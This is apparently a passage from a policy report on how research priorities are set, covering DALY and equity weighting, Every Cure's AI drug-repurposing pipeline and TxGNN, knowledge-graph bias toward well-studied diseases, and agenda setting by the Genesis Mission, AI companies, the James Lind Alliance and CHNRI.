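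DALYs can undervalue the lives of disabled people. Suppose a treatment adds ten years to the life of someone with a permanent disability that has a severity weight of 0.2. Those ten years lived with a disability count as a loss of two, so the treatment prevents a net loss of eight DALYs, compared with ten for someone without the disability. A funder that ranks treatments this way gives less priority to saving disabled people's lives.

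Analysts can avoid this by counting every added year of life as a full year. But then a treatment that extends life and also cures the disability gets no extra credit for the better health in those added years. That seems a smaller problem than treating some people's survival as less valuable. A funder can report both figures so readers can see when the choice matters.

The severity weights are also hard to set, because people who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than others expect. If analysts lowered the weight to reflect this, the disability's measured burden would fall, and so would the priority of research to treat it. A funder could ask patients which improvements they want rather than infer them from how bad the disability seems.

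Adding up DALYs across a population disadvantages small groups of patients. Suppose a severe disease affects 500 people and causes 0.6 DALYs per person each year, for a total of 300. A mild disease that causes only 0.01 DALYs per person each year but affects a million people has a total of 10,000, so it ranks far above the severe one. The National Academies report recommends collecting several measures of burden, including the burden on individuals, because a national total can't show how badly off each patient is.

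DALYs also leave out some harms. Coefficient Giving notes that GiveWell recommends treating children for parasitic worms mainly because of the effect on their education, which DALYs don't measure.

### Equity weights and the worst off

A funder that maximizes total health doesn't consider who receives it. Ten DALYs count the same whether they go to people who are already healthy or to people who have been ill since birth. *Equity weights* change this by multiplying each group's gain:

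weighted gain = (weight₁ × DALYs gained by group 1) + (weight₂ × DALYs gained by group 2) + …

Suppose one project averts 1,000 DALYs among people with mild illness and another averts 600 among people with severe illness, at the same cost. With equal weights, the first project ranks higher. If DALYs averted among the severely ill count double, the second ranks higher, by 1,200 to 1,000. The ranking changes at a weight of about 1.67, so people who disagree about the exact weight may still choose the same project.

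Coefficient Giving already weights DALYs by age, giving more weight to each DALY lost when a 10-year-old dies than when a 70-year-old does. It based these weights on GiveWell's, which drew partly on a survey of people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued children's lives much more highly than adults'. Asking the people a program is meant to help is better than leaving the choice of weights to the funder's staff, though a majority's preferences could work against a minority.

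Equity weights have two main weaknesses. People disagree about who is worst off, since the sickest patients may not be the poorest or the youngest. Moderate weights may also change very little. In the example above, removing the severe disease would have to count about 33 times as much per DALY to match removing the mild one. A funder who used that weight would give up about 33 years of healthy life among the mildly ill to gain one among the severely ill. Some people would accept this because they don't think many small benefits can outweigh a large one. Others would say it ignores a great deal of suffering.

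### The case for and against favoring rare diseases

Clinical trials have large fixed costs, so research on a rare disease usually gains less health per dollar. Suppose a rare disease and a common one are equally severe, and nobody else is working on either. $10 million could fund the development of either a treatment that helps 20 people with the rare disease or one that helps 400 people with the common disease.

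The argument for helping the 20 patients is that they are just as ill as the others and have a worse chance of treatment only because their disease is rare. If every funder maximized health per dollar, patients like them might never get a treatment. Many people think a fair health system owes everyone some chance of help, even when helping them costs more.

The argument against is that each of the 400 has the same claim to help. If the funder helps the 20, 380 more people go without treatment. The 400 would be passed over because their disease is common, which is no more their fault than having a rare disease is the fault of the 20. Supporters of rare-disease research often describe individual patients, while the people who would have benefited from the alternative are harder to identify, so it is easy to underestimate the harm of choosing the smaller group.

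One compromise is a lottery in which each group's chance is proportional to its size, so the group of 20 would have about a 5% chance of being chosen. A funder with a large budget could get a similar result by reserving about 5% for rare diseases. Both approaches give every patient some chance of help, with a limited reduction in the total health gain.

Extra weight is easiest to justify when it is based on a disease's severity and lack of treatment. Many rare diseases would qualify, as would some common ones, but mild or treatable rare diseases would not. Extra weight for rarity itself would encourage an agent to split common diseases into rare subtypes, as companies did under the Orphan Drug Act.

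Both sides can look for ways to lower the fixed cost. For example, researchers testing an approved drug against a rare disease already know a good deal about its safety and can skip some of the early testing. If that cut the cost of helping the 20 patients from $10 million to $500,000, helping them would produce as much health per dollar as helping the 400, and the funder would not need to give them extra weight.

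## AI drug repurposing for diseases without treatments

Drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs, is one way to lower the cost of helping a small group of patients. The nonprofit Every Cure uses an AI system that scores thousands of drugs against thousands of diseases, and people then choose which matches to pursue. Co-Scientist and Robin instead start from a goal that people set.

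David Fajgenbaum, a doctor and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded Every Cure in 2022. He has Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the organs, and nearly died of it five times before trying sirolimus, a drug for kidney transplant patients. More than 12 years later, he is still well.

### How a knowledge graph produces a score

A knowledge graph is a network that links things such as drugs, genes, proteins and diseases by their relationships, for example "this drug blocks this protein". If a drug blocks a protein that is overactive in a disease with no treatment, the graph connects the drug to the disease through that protein, even if no paper has mentioned the two together.

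Technical documentation from Every Cure describes how its software turns such connections into scores:

1. It merges many biomedical databases into one graph.
2. It converts each drug and disease into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Items with similar links, or similar descriptions in medical text, get similar numbers.
3. It trains a model on pairs in which the drug already treats the disease, so that the model learns what those pairs have in common.
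4. It applies the model to all the other pairs and gives each a score between 0 and 1.

The system covers about 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases, which make some 75 million pairs, according to 6abc's *Overheard with Ajay Raju featuring Dr. David Fajgenbaum* (2026). Every Cure says that only about 4,000 of those diseases have an approved drug, which leaves 14,000 without one. Every Cure's main funder, the US health research agency ARPA-H, gives the number without one as 9,000 in *MATRIX*. Such counts depend on how finely people divide diseases, as counts did under the Orphan Drug Act.

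A score of 0.99 doesn't mean a drug has a 99% chance of working. Suppose 10,000 of the 75 million pairs would help patients, and a model gives high scores to 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 good pairs and about 75,000 bad ones, so only about one in nine high scores would be right. The FDA's Mitra Ahadpour said at a public meeting in August 2026 that a high score "just tells us where to look" (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Drug Repurposing*, 2026, transcript).

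One score per disease can also hide differences between patients. At the same meeting, Matt Hall of the NIH described laboratory tests of approved drugs on cells from several people with Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. One drug worked on one patient's cells but not on cells from others.

### From 75 million pairs to 14 programs

Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows how many ideas survived each stage by the end of 2025.

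| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 75 million |
| Ideas that staff assessed | About 8,000 |
| Medical reviews, which take a couple of days | 99 |
| Deep dives, which take several months | 16 |
| Endorsements by the Scientific Advisory Council | 11 |
| Active programs | 9 |

The software narrowed the field the most, but people rejected nearly 99% of the ideas they assessed before those ideas reached the first full medical review. According to Fajgenbaum's talk in the Reagan-Udall Foundation transcript, by August 2026 Every Cure's staff had assessed almost 15,000 ideas, nearly all from the AI system, and the organization had 14 active programs. Three were in laboratory studies, and a handful were in clinical research or about to enter trials. For a few others, Every Cure was working out which patients should get the drug.

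ARPA-H first awarded Every Cure $48.3 million to build the system. In February 2026 it promised up to $76 million more over three years for laboratory studies of at least 20 ideas and clinical trials of 10, according to RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). Most of the new public money will therefore pay for validation. Every Cure also has a five-year, $60 million commitment through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program run by TED.

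A few patients have already benefited from drugs that Every Cure supports, but it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

- *Rosai-Dorfman disease.* In this rare disease, immune cells build up in the body. Every Cure's system gave lenalidomide a high score, and staff worked with a doctor, Luke Chen, to get it into the main American cancer guidelines. Lenalidomide with dexamethasone is now a preferred first treatment.
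- *Cerebral folate deficiency.* Too little of the vitamin folate reaches the brain, and folinic acid, also called leucovorin, can help. The FDA recently approved it for a very rare form of the condition. But the FDA's Emily Freilich said that it was already basically the standard treatment.
- *Castleman disease.* The system ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, first for a patient who had not responded to other treatments. *When every drug becomes a possibility* reports that the patient has been in remission for more than two and a half years. This is one patient, and the article comes from Elsevier, which supplies data for the system.

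Fajgenbaum's teams have also repurposed 14 drugs over the past decade or so, starting with sirolimus. Those results mostly came from studying one disease at a time, so they aren't evidence that scoring every drug-disease pair works better.

### How people choose among the high scores

Every Cure's medical team judges whether each treatment is likely to be effective, impactful and feasible. The strongest ideas go to the Scientific Advisory Council, a group of physicians, researchers and former regulators, which decides whether to endorse them. According to its annual report, Every Cure also aims for the greatest impact per dollar and unit of time, and favors treatments that companies have no reason to develop.

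That last principle covers part of counterfactual impact, but neither it nor any of the three criteria covers the chance that a university or another nonprofit will run the same trial. The later laboratory and clinical studies address safety, since an approved drug may still be dangerous at a new dose or in sicker patients.

Every Cure has published more about how it measures need. *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape* (Sharp, Fragola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 22,701 diseases on 11 criteria. These cover patients' suffering, the standard of existing treatment and access to care, and each disease's total is a weighted sum of its scores. The exercise took about an hour and cost $120, or roughly half a cent per disease.

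The model ranked diseases in much the same order as experts, with a correlation of 0.845 for mortality and 0.822 for years of healthy life lost, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Sharp and colleagues used only 30 diseases to develop the instructions and another 10 to test them. A language model probably has the least information about the most obscure diseases, so these results may not hold for the other 22,661.

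A related project at the University of Pennsylvania began with a fixed formula for discarding drug-disease pairs. Penn Medicine's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project* explains that the team dropped the formula because users have different priorities. Its dashboard now shows separate scores for factors such as unmet need, economic feasibility and regulatory feasibility, and users choose how to weight them. A foundation that doesn't need to earn its money back could give economic feasibility almost no weight.

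Every Cure makes more of the first stage public than the second. It publishes its lists of drugs and diseases, its knowledge graph and the graph-based scores for all pairs, with a warning that the scores "indicate biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". The datasets it lists don't include reviewers' reasons for rejecting thousands of ideas. Those reasons would help other researchers, because an idea that Every Cure rejected as too expensive might suit a hospital that already treats patients with the disease.

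### TxGNN and diseases with no known drug

A model that learns from existing treatments has no direct examples to learn from when a disease has no treatment. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) described TxGNN, an influential attempt to solve this problem from Harvard and other institutions. The model covered 17,080 diseases and nearly 8,000 drugs.

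TxGNN looks for diseases that resemble the untreated one in the graph, for example because they involve the same genes or cause the same symptoms. It then mixes their embeddings into that of the untreated disease:

new embedding = (1 − *w*) × the disease's own embedding + *w* × a weighted average for similar diseases

The weight *w* is larger when the disease has fewer known drugs. So if an untreated muscle disease shares most of its biology with a treatable one, drugs for the treatable disease will score higher for the untreated one.

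How Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN matters as much as the method. They hid every treatment for whole groups of related diseases, along with some of the biological links, and checked whether the model could find the treatments. Researchers ordinarily hide some known treatments at random. Most of those belong to diseases with several other drugs, so the model has plenty of clues. Compared with eight other methods, TxGNN improved accuracy by 49.2% in predicting which drugs treat a disease and by 35.1% in predicting which drugs patients with it should avoid.

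These are relative gains, so they don't show how often a prediction is right. The hidden diseases also had known treatments, because otherwise nobody could have checked the answers. Such diseases may be easier to treat, and their biology better understood, than the ones the model is meant to help. TxGNN's predictions also tended to agree with doctors' off-label prescriptions at a large health system. That makes the predictions more believable, but doctors had already found those drugs without the model.

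The field has since moved toward combining methods and testing the results. Fajgenbaum says Every Cure now uses well over a dozen approaches to produce its score. Marinka Zitnik, who led the TxGNN work, sits on Every Cure's technical advisory council. Donald Lo of REMEDi4ALL, a European repurposing consortium, told the August meeting that the foundation Cures Within Reach has started a program with Biohub to validate AI repurposing systems. A fair comparison would record each system's predictions before laboratory tests begin.

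### Well-studied diseases have an advantage

A heavily studied disease has more links in a knowledge graph, so a drug has more ways to connect to it. *Implications of topological imbalance for representation learning on biomedical knowledge graphs* (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2022) found that models tended to rank heavily connected items highly whatever the question, and that adding random links could change a gene's rank. The paper doesn't measure this bias in Every Cure's current scores, but it shows that a high score can partly reflect how much people have written about something.

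Pam Gavin, who heads the National Organization for Rare Disorders, raised the same concern at the August meeting. Gavin warned that choosing diseases by the number of patients or the volume of data favors conditions that are already well studied and that hospitals record properly. Rare diseases often lack their own codes in medical records, so even a large patient database can miss them.

A rule that demands clinical evidence has a similar effect. The nonprofit Reboot Rx looks for generic drugs that might treat cancer. Its *Our Priorities & Progress* describes how the nonprofit analyzed more than 500,000 studies, found over 100 drugs with promising clinical data, and narrowed these to 26 and then to five. This is a sensible way to find treatments that are nearly ready for patients, but it can't find a drug that no one with the disease has taken yet.

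There are also signs that these systems can help with obscure diseases. Hall said that Translator, an NIH program that searches biomedical knowledge with AI, suggested guanfacine for SHINE syndrome. The condition had no treatments and very little research, and a child who took the drug became visibly better at coloring. Every Cure's nine programs at the end of 2025 included Bachmann-Bupp syndrome, which doctors have identified in about 20 people worldwide, as well as breast cancer and depression. But people chose those programs, so the mix can't show whether the scores are fair to rare diseases.

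One correction is to rank drugs separately for each disease. Suppose the best drug for a well-studied disease scores 0.97 and the best for an obscure one scores 0.62. On a single list, hundreds of other drugs for the first disease might rank above the best drug for the second. Separate lists would put each disease's best drug first. The drawback is that every disease has a highest-scoring drug, even if no existing drug would work, so reviewers would spend more time on false leads.

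Gavin suggested setting aside part of the portfolio for severe rare diseases with little data but a credible biological reason to expect a benefit. That seems the better safeguard because it limits how much of the portfolio can go to false leads. Every Cure publishes both its graph and its scores, so outsiders could measure the bias directly. They could check whether diseases with more links get higher scores, then remove links from a well-studied disease and see how far its scores fall.

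### Nobody profits from a new use for a generic drug

Even a correct prediction may never be tested in a trial, because more than 80% of approved drugs are generic. Suppose a $10 million trial would show that a generic drug prevents $100 million in hospital bills. If five companies make the drug and each would earn an extra $500,000, none of them will pay for the trial. An insurer might save more, but would rather let another insurer pay. Research!America (2026) describes this as a case where society gains a lot but no single party gains enough to fund the evidence.

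The Orphan Drug Act's exclusivity doesn't solve this, because doctors can prescribe another company's version of the same generic off-label. Research!America suggests funding the missing studies through grants, bonds, or schemes that put some of the public savings from one new use into research on the next.

Adding a new use to a drug's label is a separate obstacle. Janet Woodcock, a former acting FDA commissioner who sits on Every Cure's board, said generic companies often don't want a new use on their labels because it brings extra safety monitoring. Under the MODERN Labeling Act, the FDA can now update some generic labels itself, and it issued its first such change in June 2026. But the evidence must still meet the usual standard, and the law provides no money to produce it.

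A drug's label matters less for insurance coverage in the United States than in Europe. Susan Cantrell, who heads an association of pharmacists working for US insurers, said that approval for a use doesn't guarantee coverage and isn't always required for it. European insurers are much less likely to pay for off-label use, which Lo said gives researchers there a stronger reason to seek a label change. Companies will usually accept a small loss to add the new use when public money has paid for the evidence.

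Companies are unlikely to do this work because there is no market for these drugs. That makes the drugs a good choice for a nonprofit, but it also means somebody has to plan the whole route to patients. Gavin would require every candidate to have a plan stating who is responsible, what evidence comes next, who will supply the drug and what insurers will need to see.

### Keep "likely to work" separate from "worth pursuing"

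Whether to spend money on a drug depends on how likely it is to work, which is a question of biology, and also on how ill the patients are, what a trial would cost and who else might run one. Combining these factors into a single score can make it hard to tell which one gave a drug its high rank.

Averaging makes this worse. Suppose a dashboard gives equal weight to four scores.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
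|---|---|---|
| Biological plausibility | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Unmet need | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Economic feasibility | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Regulatory feasibility | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | **0.72** | **0.70** |

A ranking that doesn't multiply by the chance of success can rank a drug first even though it almost certainly won't work. Expected health gain per dollar includes this multiplication, so a near-zero chance of success greatly lowers the result. But plausibility scores aren't probabilities, so using them in this calculation requires first checking how often drugs with a given score succeed.

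Combining judgments of a drug's biological plausibility and its trial's feasibility can also distort later predictions. Every Cure uses its reviewers' comments to improve its system's rankings. If a reviewer rejects a drug because a trial would need patients from 12 countries, and the software records only "rejected", the rejection may train the model to rate the drug as biologically implausible. The model could then give lower scores to similar drugs for other rare diseases, where trials face the same difficulty.

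A research agent should keep two records for each repurposing idea. One should contain the plausibility score, the evidence behind it and how much data exists on the disease. The other should contain the decision, the reasons for it and who made it. The agent should reconsider a drug rejected as implausible when new biological evidence appears, and one rejected because of cost when a trial becomes cheaper or a funder comes forward.

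## Who sets the agenda: governments, AI companies and patients

Which problems researchers study can depend as much on who decides as on how the problems are scored. Governments, AI companies, and groups of patients and doctors have all drawn up research agendas.

| | US Genesis Mission | AI companies | James Lind Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Federal officials | Company staff | Patients, carers and clinicians |
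| By what criteria? | National importance, suitability for AI, the administration's priorities | Each company's own aims | Importance to people with the condition, and no reliable answer yet |
| Do they publish reasons? | A short justification for each problem | Sometimes, in announcements and essays | The questions people sent in, and how the group narrowed them |
| Who can object before the choice? | Other agencies, and Congress through the budget | Company leaders and investors | Anyone affected who answers the survey |

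### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Its platform combines supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models, including agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) set out how officials would choose the problems:

1. The Secretary of Energy had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges "of national importance" that the mission might help solve. They had to span areas such as nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.
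2. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies to expand it.
3. The secretary updates the list every year to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities.

None of these steps includes public comment, and the order gives nobody a right to challenge the list in court.

The first list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, reflected the department that wrote it. Of its 26 challenges, 11 concerned nuclear energy, weapons, materials or waste, and none had "health" in its title. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, reports that the department drew most of the challenges from projects already under way at its 17 national laboratories.

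Health got its own heading after other agencies joined the Genesis Mission. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies were taking part, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy's current list, *Genesis Mission*, has 33 challenges.

| Area | Number of challenges | Examples |
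|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | Causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer |
| Industry | 5 | Critical minerals, data centers |
| Infrastructure and energy | 7 | Fusion, the electric grid |
| Scientific discovery | 8 | Quantum algorithms, new materials |
| National security | 9 | Nuclear forensics, biological threats |

No title names climate change, mathematics, social science or neglected diseases, though some of the challenges are broader than their titles. The one on water supply includes cloud physics, and the one on drug discovery would include a search for new uses for existing drugs, partly to help people with rare diseases. But officials judging by "national importance" have little reason to favor a disease that mainly affects people in other countries.

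The published justification for each challenge mostly explains why federal agencies have the right data, laboratories and computers, not why that problem deserves the money more than another. The list includes no scores or rejected candidates, so outsiders can't tell which problems narrowly missed selection. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) also describes the government's priorities as "stress tests" for the platform, but a problem could be an excellent test of a computing system without being especially useful to solve.

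Some challenges have targets that would let people judge the results later. The target for the electric grid is at least a 10% improvement in cost and reliability, and the target for drugs is to halve development time within ten years. IFP wants fewer priorities, each with a target like these. It points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares the mission, had one goal.

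### Who gets the computing, and who can object

In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects after a merit review. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. New awards brought the total to 297 in October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

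The winning teams can use the platform's agents, supercomputers and commercial AI models. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that 342 organizations have access. Only approved teams from the first phase of awards can have accounts on the mission's shared computing service, according to the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For now, a scientist whose problem isn't on the list is unlikely to get access to the service, although the department still offers supercomputer time through older programs.

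The mission could also affect scientists who never apply to it. IFP reports that most of the award money comes from the department's regular budget, so some of it might otherwise have paid for different research. The journalist Adrian Cho describes fears that the department's Office of Science could shrink. The office spends $8.2 billion a year on subjects from biofuels to particle physics. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

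Congress has the strongest means of objecting. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Gil wants legislators to increase science funding and write the mission into law. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, but the House signaled it would not provide the extra money. But legislators have their own interests, and IFP expects some to resist a shorter list if it leaves out a laboratory in their state or district.

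The public had a clearer way to object to another proposal, a White House rule that would give political appointees control over research funding. Song (2026) reports in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* that the proposed rule drew nearly 500,000 comments. American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule, but not on a list of research challenges. Comments don't bind the government, but they put objections on record before it decides.

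### Britain chose similar fields

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025. It named five priority areas: engineering biology, frontier physics, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. Its first specific mission was to speed up drug discovery, with the aim of producing drugs ready for human trials within 100 days by 2030.

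All five areas have counterparts on the American list. The main difference is that the British priorities don't include weapons or nuclear security. In Britain, access to computing is also less closely tied to a list of problems, since researchers can apply for time on the national AI supercomputers through general calls.

The overlap isn't surprising, because both governments looked for fields where their research was already strong and AI seemed likely to help. This is sensible for one country, but if every country does the same, they will all add money to well-developed fields, and no list will include problems that lack good data or a strong research community.

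Ministers made the final choice in Britain too. The European Commission gave outsiders a more formal role in its strategy for AI in science by issuing a public call for evidence several months before it published the strategy. A public call doesn't ensure a better list, since universities and companies have more time to respond than patients do.

### AI companies and famous mathematics problems

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two famous problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option under given constraints. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes both. One is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins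 any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, these problems suit a company that wants to show what its AI can do. Experts already agreed that they were hard. In 1998, the mathematician Steve Smale put the linear programming question on a list of major problems for the 21st century. Both problems are also stated precisely, so people can agree on what counts as a solution. Checking a solution can also take little effort. The Hirsch proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

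A problem's fame is only a rough guide to its importance. Airlines and factories use linear programming to plan schedules and production, but existing methods already solve most of their problems quickly, so the new algorithm's value may be mainly theoretical at first. It is also hard to judge how much the algorithm's discovery was sped up, because mathematicians without AI might have needed decades more, while another company's AI might have found an answer within months.

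An invented example shows how strongly cheap checking can favor one problem over another.

| | Mathematics problem | Biology problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each attempt | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of checking it | $1 | $50,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Expected number of attempts | 100 | 10 |
| **Expected cost of a success** | **$10,100** | **$501,000** |

Each attempt on the biology problem is ten times as likely to succeed, but a success costs about 50 times as much. The biology result would have to be worth about 50 times as much to be an equally good use of money. Zitnik and colleagues note that methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

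When answers are easy to check, developers can also train better models, because they can reward correct answers automatically. The models then improve fastest on problems with easily checked answers, which makes those problems even more attractive to work on. A company can therefore end up doing a lot of mathematics without considering it more important than medicine.

### Using AI to improve AI

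AI companies also use their research systems for AI development. The company benefits directly, and a computer can check many of the results, for example by timing a program. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests algorithms, had sped up one important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced targets of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI was writing most of the company's production code by October 2026, though people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

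The best argument for choosing AI research is that better AI could speed up every other field. If a year of work on AI made all later medical research twice as fast, it could do more for patients than a year spent on one disease. But malaria patients benefit only if somebody then uses the better system on malaria, and laboratory tests and trials may still delay the results. Faster AI development could also create serious risks for people who had no part in the decision.

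### Anthropic's search for a new CRISPR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory where its Claude agents read papers and propose hypotheses, which human scientists then test. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours on a library of millions of DNA sequences. They found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said the pattern had not been reported before and compared it with the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

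Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology offers some of the greatest opportunities to improve human life directly, and that a small number of broadly useful tools, including CRISPR, account for much of its progress. By that reasoning, looking for the next such tool makes more sense than working on one disease at a time. The essay doesn't explain why Anthropic chose this search, but public sequence databases are unusually large and easy for agents to use.

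Some biologists objected to the announcement. One widely shared post, which the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, argued that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what the enzyme does and whether scientists can make it do something useful. Critics also pointed to earlier research on the subject.

The dispute was mostly about how much credit the finding deserved. Nobody outside the company had a comparable chance to argue beforehand about whether the 950 agents should look for something else, such as enzymes that break down a particular toxin. But the run took less than a day, so an outside suggestion would have taken little time to try.

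### Companies lend their systems to other scientists

Companies can widen their agendas by letting outsiders choose the questions. In 2025, Google first offered Co-Scientist to research organizations that applied to a "trusted tester" program. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how bacteria exchange DNA across species. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* that in about two days it reached essentially the same explanation the researchers had reached through years of unpublished experiments.

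That article also describes how Co-Scientist changed the way researchers pursued an aim they had chosen themselves. Dewpoint Therapeutics had been trying to break up certain clusters of molecules in cells. The system suggested gluing them together instead, which might block a gene linked to cancer. The researchers had not considered this approach.

Anthropic's AI for Science program, which opened in May 2025 with an emphasis on biology, offered up to $20,000 in free use of its models over six months. The company judged applications on scientific merit, potential impact and technical feasibility, and screened them for biological risks. These criteria are reasonable, but the company decides what counts as impact. Free use of the models doesn't pay for laboratory tests, so the program most helps scientists who already have a laboratory or need only a computer.

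The Genesis Mission is a larger route to companies' AI systems, and the government chooses who can use it. The American Institute of Physics reports that members of the mission's consortium promised more than $800 million in contributions, including $40 million in AI use and cloud computing from Google. Scientists still need a project that fits the mission's list of challenges, or a company's interests if they apply to the company directly.

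### Patients and clinicians agree a top ten

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, starts with the people who live with a disease or treat it. It runs priority setting partnerships, each usually about one condition, in five main steps:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group and agree on the scope.
2. A public survey asks people which questions about the condition they want researchers to answer.
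3. The organizers combine similar questions and remove those that reliable research has already answered.
4. A second survey reduces the list to perhaps 25 questions.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet for a workshop, discuss their rankings in small groups and agree on a top ten.

*Priority setting partnership to identify the top 10 research priorities for the management of Parkinson's disease* (Deane, Flaherty and colleagues, 2014) describes one case. About 1,000 people sent in 4,100 responses, which the team reduced to 94 unanswered questions. After a second survey, 27 people at a workshop chose the final ten. They put treatments for balance problems and falls first, followed by ways to reduce stress and anxiety.

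A research agent working from the published literature might well have chosen a problem other than falls, such as slowing the death of brain cells. The patients wanted a cure too, but the partnership was about managing the disease in the meantime. One bad fall can end a person's independence, though falls may seem a less exciting topic.

In *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments prioritised by 14 partnerships with those in registered clinical trials, counting how many in each group were drugs, vaccines or other biological products.

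| | Share that were drugs, vaccines or biological products |
|---|---|
| Priorities of patients and clinicians | 18% |
| Trials without commercial sponsors | 37% |
| Trials with commercial sponsors | 86% |

Companies have an obvious reason to test drugs, since they can't patent treatments such as exercise classes. Profit is a weaker explanation for the gap in trials that companies don't run. Researchers may find drug trials easier to design, because a placebo pill makes a good comparison and a placebo for physiotherapy is hard to devise.

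The mismatch shows that leaving the choice to companies and researchers produces a different agenda from the one that patients and clinicians choose together. It doesn't prove that researchers run too many drug trials, because the comparison counts treatments, not money or health gains, and patients can't ask for a drug that nobody has thought of.

The method has limits. People who answer surveys and attend workshops may differ from other patients, especially those who are very ill or don't speak English. A charity or hospital has to organize and pay for each partnership, so a disease without an active charity may never get a top ten. Each list covers one condition, so it can't help a funder choose between Parkinson's disease and asthma.

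The alliance can't make funders or anyone else act on its top ten lists, and researchers often have to turn a broad priority such as "balance and falls" into a question that a study can answer. But a patient who disagrees with the result can see which questions the group considered and at what stage it dropped the ones it rejected, which isn't possible with the Genesis Mission's list.

### Experts score the options, and others set the weights

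The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, or CHNRI, developed a method for comparing many different research proposals. It grew out of the Global Forum for Health Research, the foundation that popularized the 10/90 gap. Rudan, Gibson and colleagues (2008) explain the method in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments*. Experts propose research options and judge each one on five standard criteria:

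- *Answerability*: can researchers answer the question ethically?
- *Effectiveness*: would the resulting treatment or program work?
- *Deliverability*: could health systems afford it and provide it?
- *Burden reduction*: could it prevent a large share of the disease?
- *Equity*: would it help the people who are worst off?

An expert gives 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if undecided, and leaves a question blank if they don't know enough to judge. The average of the answers is the option's score on that criterion. If eight of ten experts answer yes and two are undecided, the score is (8 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.9.

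A wider group of stakeholders, such as parents, health workers and officials, can then rank the criteria by importance. With five criteria, the middle rank is 3, so the organizers divide 3 by each criterion's average rank to get its weight. A criterion with an average rank of 2 gets a weight of 1.5. The final score is a weighted average:

priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of weights

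Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects on childhood pneumonia. Option A would develop a better vaccine, and option B would test ways for village health workers to give antibiotics. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Average rank | Weight | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Deliverability | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
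| Burden reduction | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Equity | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Score with equal weights** | | | **0.66** | **0.68** |
| **Score with stakeholders' weights** | | | **0.69** | **0.65** |

With equal weights, the antibiotic project comes out slightly ahead. The stakeholders care most about reducing the burden of disease, so the vaccine comes first under their weights, even though the experts' answers are the same. The table also makes it easy to object to a specific part of the decision. A nurse who thinks the vaccine would be hard to keep cold can challenge its deliverability score without disputing the rest.

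In practice, organizers have often skipped the weighting step because involving a wider group takes time. The experts then judge how each option performs and, by default, treat all the criteria as equally important. They also propose the options, so a question that no expert suggests can't be chosen.

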